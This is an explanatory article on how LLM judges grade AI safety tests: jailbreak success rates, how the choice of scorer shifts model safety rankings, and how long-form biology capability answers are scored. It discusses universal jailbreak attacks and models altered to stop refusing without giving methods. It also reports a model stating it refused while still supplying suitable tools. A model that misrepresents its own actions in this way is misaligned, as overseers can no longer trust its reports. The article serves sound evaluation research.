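Stricter grading reduces false alarms but misses more real successes. Timm and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer for compliance, relevance and the harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the checks had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

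The first of these figures may be too favourable, because the researchers re-examined every case where the human label and the automated grade differed, but none where they agreed. Relabelling could therefore only increase agreement between them.

FAR.AI's main count is well protected against false alarms. The group counts an attack as universal only if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject area, so an attack could qualify through false alarms alone only if they occurred on at least 54 requests. Misses are a bigger problem. If the 23.6% miss rate applied to every attack, one that worked on all the requests would score about 76% and barely qualify, and one that worked on 90% would score about 69% and fail. The most effective attacks may produce clearer answers that the grader misses less often, but the count is still more likely to be too low than too high.

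*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also found that automated grading undercounted successful attacks. One person labelled 618 answers, chosen mainly because the grader had been inconsistent or had given no verdict, and found 494 successful attacks where the automated labels showed 402. The person agreed with the grader's final label only 56% of the time when its five verdicts were split, and 79% of the time when they were unanimous. Using the person's labels where available raised the measured success rate against each safeguard by at most 6 percentage points.

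Automated graders may miss harmful advice more often when it looks like ordinary professional advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Violent content is often recognisable from its wording, but a judge may need financial knowledge to see that a calm, carefully hedged recommendation would ruin the person who followed it.

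## Whether the choice of grader changes which model looks safe

A safety grader that is too strict or too lenient can still rank models correctly if it makes similar errors on all of them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much model rankings change with the grader. They used five benchmarks of harmful requests whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions, rubric and scale. Then they applied every scorer to every prompt set, for 25 combinations.

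The study covered 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three were versions altered to stop refusing, and six were other fine-tuned versions (models given further training), some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers. The table shows the results for prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
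|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | No refusal, with specific and convincing content | 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | Compliance that breaks a usage policy (4 or 5 out of 5) | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The share of these answers rated unsafe was therefore 97% or 12%, depending on the scorer. Much of the gap probably comes from how the scorers define "unsafe". A general explanation of how data breaches expose private information counts as an answer but may contain no specific harmful details.

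Across the whole study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which flags nearly everything, probably doesn't explain this difference, because the spreads reported for individual prompt sets are too small to include it. But scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

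The choice of scorer mattered less when the requests were clear. StrongREJECT's prompts were chosen to have specific answers that a grader could check, and the scorers' unsafe rates on them had an average standard deviation of 0.107. The figure was 0.197 for HarmEval's prompts, which had been filtered for toxic wording.

### Which rankings held

Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer and ranked the 13 models under each of the other 20 combinations. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking changed little. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the three models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe.

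The order in the middle of the ranking was much less certain. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged across nine places. Meditron3, a medical model, and Llama-Finance-8B each ranged across six. A bank choosing between two finance models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark it used, though either would lead it to avoid a model that never refuses.

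Some of this movement would occur in any ranking, because models with similar unsafe rates easily swap places. The 20 combinations vary both the prompts and the grader, so the grader doesn't account for all nine places. The study doesn't report how far each model moved when only the grader changed.

### Whether the benchmarks measure the same harm

Two benchmarks can both report a score for "privacy" and measure different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked for this with a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. For each harm, they calculated two average rank correlations between lists of the 13 models:

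- **Same harm, different benchmarks:** for example, the ranking on fraud in one benchmark against the ranking on fraud in another.
- **Different harms, same benchmark:** for example, the ranking on fraud against the ranking on malware in the same benchmark.

If the benchmarks really measure fraud, the first correlation should be higher than the second.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes |
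|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
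| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

The count of four passes out of ten means little by itself, because three of the four passed by less than 0.01, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The large gaps in the last three rows are better evidence. A benchmark's rankings of the models on other harms predict its privacy ranking better than another benchmark's privacy ranking does.

Even the passes don't show that a benchmark isolates one kind of harm. Most correlations in the second column are around 0.8, so a model that helps with fraud usually helps with other harms too. Two benchmarks may give similar results on fraud mainly because both measure a general willingness to comply.

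Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that harms such as fraud are easier to define by concrete behaviour, while whether a reply about politics or privacy is harmful depends more on context. They read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found questions about sensitive topics, which models often answered with a refusal and an explanation. A scorer that checks for any ethical concern may flag the explanation, while one that checks for usable detail accepts it. Other disputed prompts asked how someone might react to having their travel history secretly collected, and the scorers differed on whether reflecting on this was unsafe.

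The prompts may also be partly responsible. The study matched categories by name, so "political campaigning" could cover quite different requests in two benchmarks.

These results don't show which scorer was right, because nobody labelled the answers by hand. The judges are also from 2023 (ChatGLM2-6B) and 2024 (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B), and current judges might agree more, at least where the definitions match. Three of the scorers used GPT-4o mini, so their different results come from the rubric and the rest of the scoring set-up. But no two judges applied the same rubric, so the study can't show how much the judge model matters. A useful follow-up would give one current judge all five rubrics and compare its verdicts with people's.

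Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing every safety score with its full scoring set-up, including the judge's version, the rubric and the threshold, and rechecking judges as models' answers change. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new safety scores directly with those in earlier cards.

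### How evaluators grade long answers about biology

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Developers want to know what the model can do even if it normally refuses, so they often test versions trained not to refuse. Some tests are multiple choice, but others require a long plan or explanation that only a specialist can fully assess.

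According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used its o1-preview model to grade such answers, with questions and detailed rubrics it had written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI checked the grades against those of one "trusted biosecurity expert", then adjusted the rubric and the grader. This is better than no check, but one expert's grades can't show whether other specialists would agree. If OpenAI measured agreement on the answers it had used for the adjustments, the result would also overstate how well the grader matches the expert.

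In an early test, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an LLM grader could score plans too high. The test used a harmless task, genetically modifying a petunia. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a rubric that scored each plan from 0 to 10, with 5 or more meaning feasible. The LLM graded each plan ten times, and the median was used as the score. It rated 86% of o1-preview's plans feasible, but when specialists regraded a small sample of the plans rated feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70% of them.

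The LLM and the specialists disagreed mainly about a DNA carrier, which the rubric required plans to name. The LLM often accepted a generic one, while the specialists followed the rubric closely and did not. Pencharz and colleagues weren't sure that naming the carrier made success more likely, so the rubric may have been at fault. They add that such problems are hard to foresee and tend to appear when newer models write more detailed answers.

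The specialists checked only plans that the LLM had rated feasible, so they could find plans it had overrated but not workable plans it had rejected. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader would underrate a valid method missing from the rubric. In a safety test, underrating is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a capable model look harmless.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reports a more systematic check. Three biologists with doctorates had graded 48 long answers about laboratory techniques, and the researchers measured how far other graders' scores were from the biologists' average.

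| Grader | Average error (share of the scale) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole rubric at once | 12% |
| GPT-4o, whole rubric at once | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, one item at a time | 16% |
| People with at most introductory college biology | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric at once | 26% |

Changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to Claude 3.5 Haiku more than doubled the error, but having Haiku check one item at a time removed most of the difference. GPT-4.1's advantage over the non-specialists was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between individual graders.

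These averages don't show whether the graders were too strict or too lenient. All 48 answers came from Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about grading the longer, more sophisticated plans that current models write. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their graders against specialists before using them.

Some evaluators still rely on a specialist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a study in which people wrote laboratory protocols with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3 Max. One specialist graded every protocol against 14 indicators. Beam's group produced fewer protocols that scored above zero and had a lower top score. If the specialist was equally strict with both groups, that strictness would affect this comparison less than the absolute scores. But with only one grader, nobody can measure how much another specialist would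 have disagreed. The protocols were also never tested in a laboratory.

### How the scoring rule changes the comparison

An easier answer format can hide an improvement that matters for safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test when the models had to pick one correct option. When SecureBio required them to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but the single-answer format was probably too easy to separate the two models.

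How a grader scores refusals can have a larger effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's released models scored about 0% on its long biology questions because they always refused, while experts scored about 20%. A zero caused by refusals shows that the safeguard worked, but it doesn't measure what the model knows.

OpenAI now uses the opposite rule when it estimates capability. It says it counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, so its scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of those jumps to safety training rather than greater ability.

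SecureBio's World Class Biology test shows how this choice can reverse a ranking. It has 96 questions that require written answers, which a grader checks for things they must and must not contain. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.4. The table is calculated from SecureBio's published scores, assuming that refused questions scored zero.

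| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 53% | 48% |
| Leave out | 56% | 57% |
| Count as right | 58% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 looks more capable under the first rule and GPT-5.4 under the third. Leaving refusals out helps a model that refuses the questions it would have got wrong.

A refusal can also contain the answer. On a set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to recommend a tool for a risky purpose and then listed suitable tools as general information. In one task, it said it was refusing in every run but still earned points. A grader that removes every reply with a refusal statement would miss some real help, much as refusal phrases can mislead a grader of attacks.

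### What a grading error could do to a release decision

A grader that wrongly flags answers in a test of attacks makes a model look more dangerous, while one that wrongly rejects answers in a capability test makes it look less dangerous. Calling a grader "strict" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer also names the test.

As the first section explained, the same judge can underrate strong models and overrate weak ones, so a model near a threshold can score on the wrong side of it. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 78% (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1), just under a warning mark of 80%. A model that is right 15% of the time would score 22%, just above an expert baseline of 20%.

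We have to infer the consequences for a release from how companies use the scores. If a score is too low, a company could release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. That would be hardest to correct for an open-weight model, because the company can't recall downloaded copies. If a score is too high, the company might delay a useful model or block legitimate biology research.

In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A grading error of about 0.01 could have moved the first score across that threshold. Such an error probably wouldn't have changed the release, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Those models have filters, access controls and protection against theft.

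Anthropic says it doubts another automated test in the same card, on designing DNA that gets past DNA suppliers' screening. The test's scoring can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

Anthropic's decision about novel weapons depends more on human raters. Anthropic considered whether the model can replace one of a few world-leading specialists and concluded that it can't. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 for help at that level. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, both below 4. Anthropic restricted access to the riskiest biology help anyway, so a mistaken rating would have mattered less.

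An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it relies on subjective ratings from what may be fewer than ten experts. It calls for more experts and independent checks of the evidence. That is reasonable, because three people who disagree this widely can't show what most chemists would think.

Outsiders also need to know what result would have changed the decision. Reed and colleagues assessed OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports on models released in spring 2025 using a checklist that includes whether the developer had compared an automated grader with people or other graders. OpenAI's account of its long biology questions at least partly met 8 of the 22 applicable items. None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions about risk, so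 a reader who finds a grading error can't tell whether it was large enough to change them.
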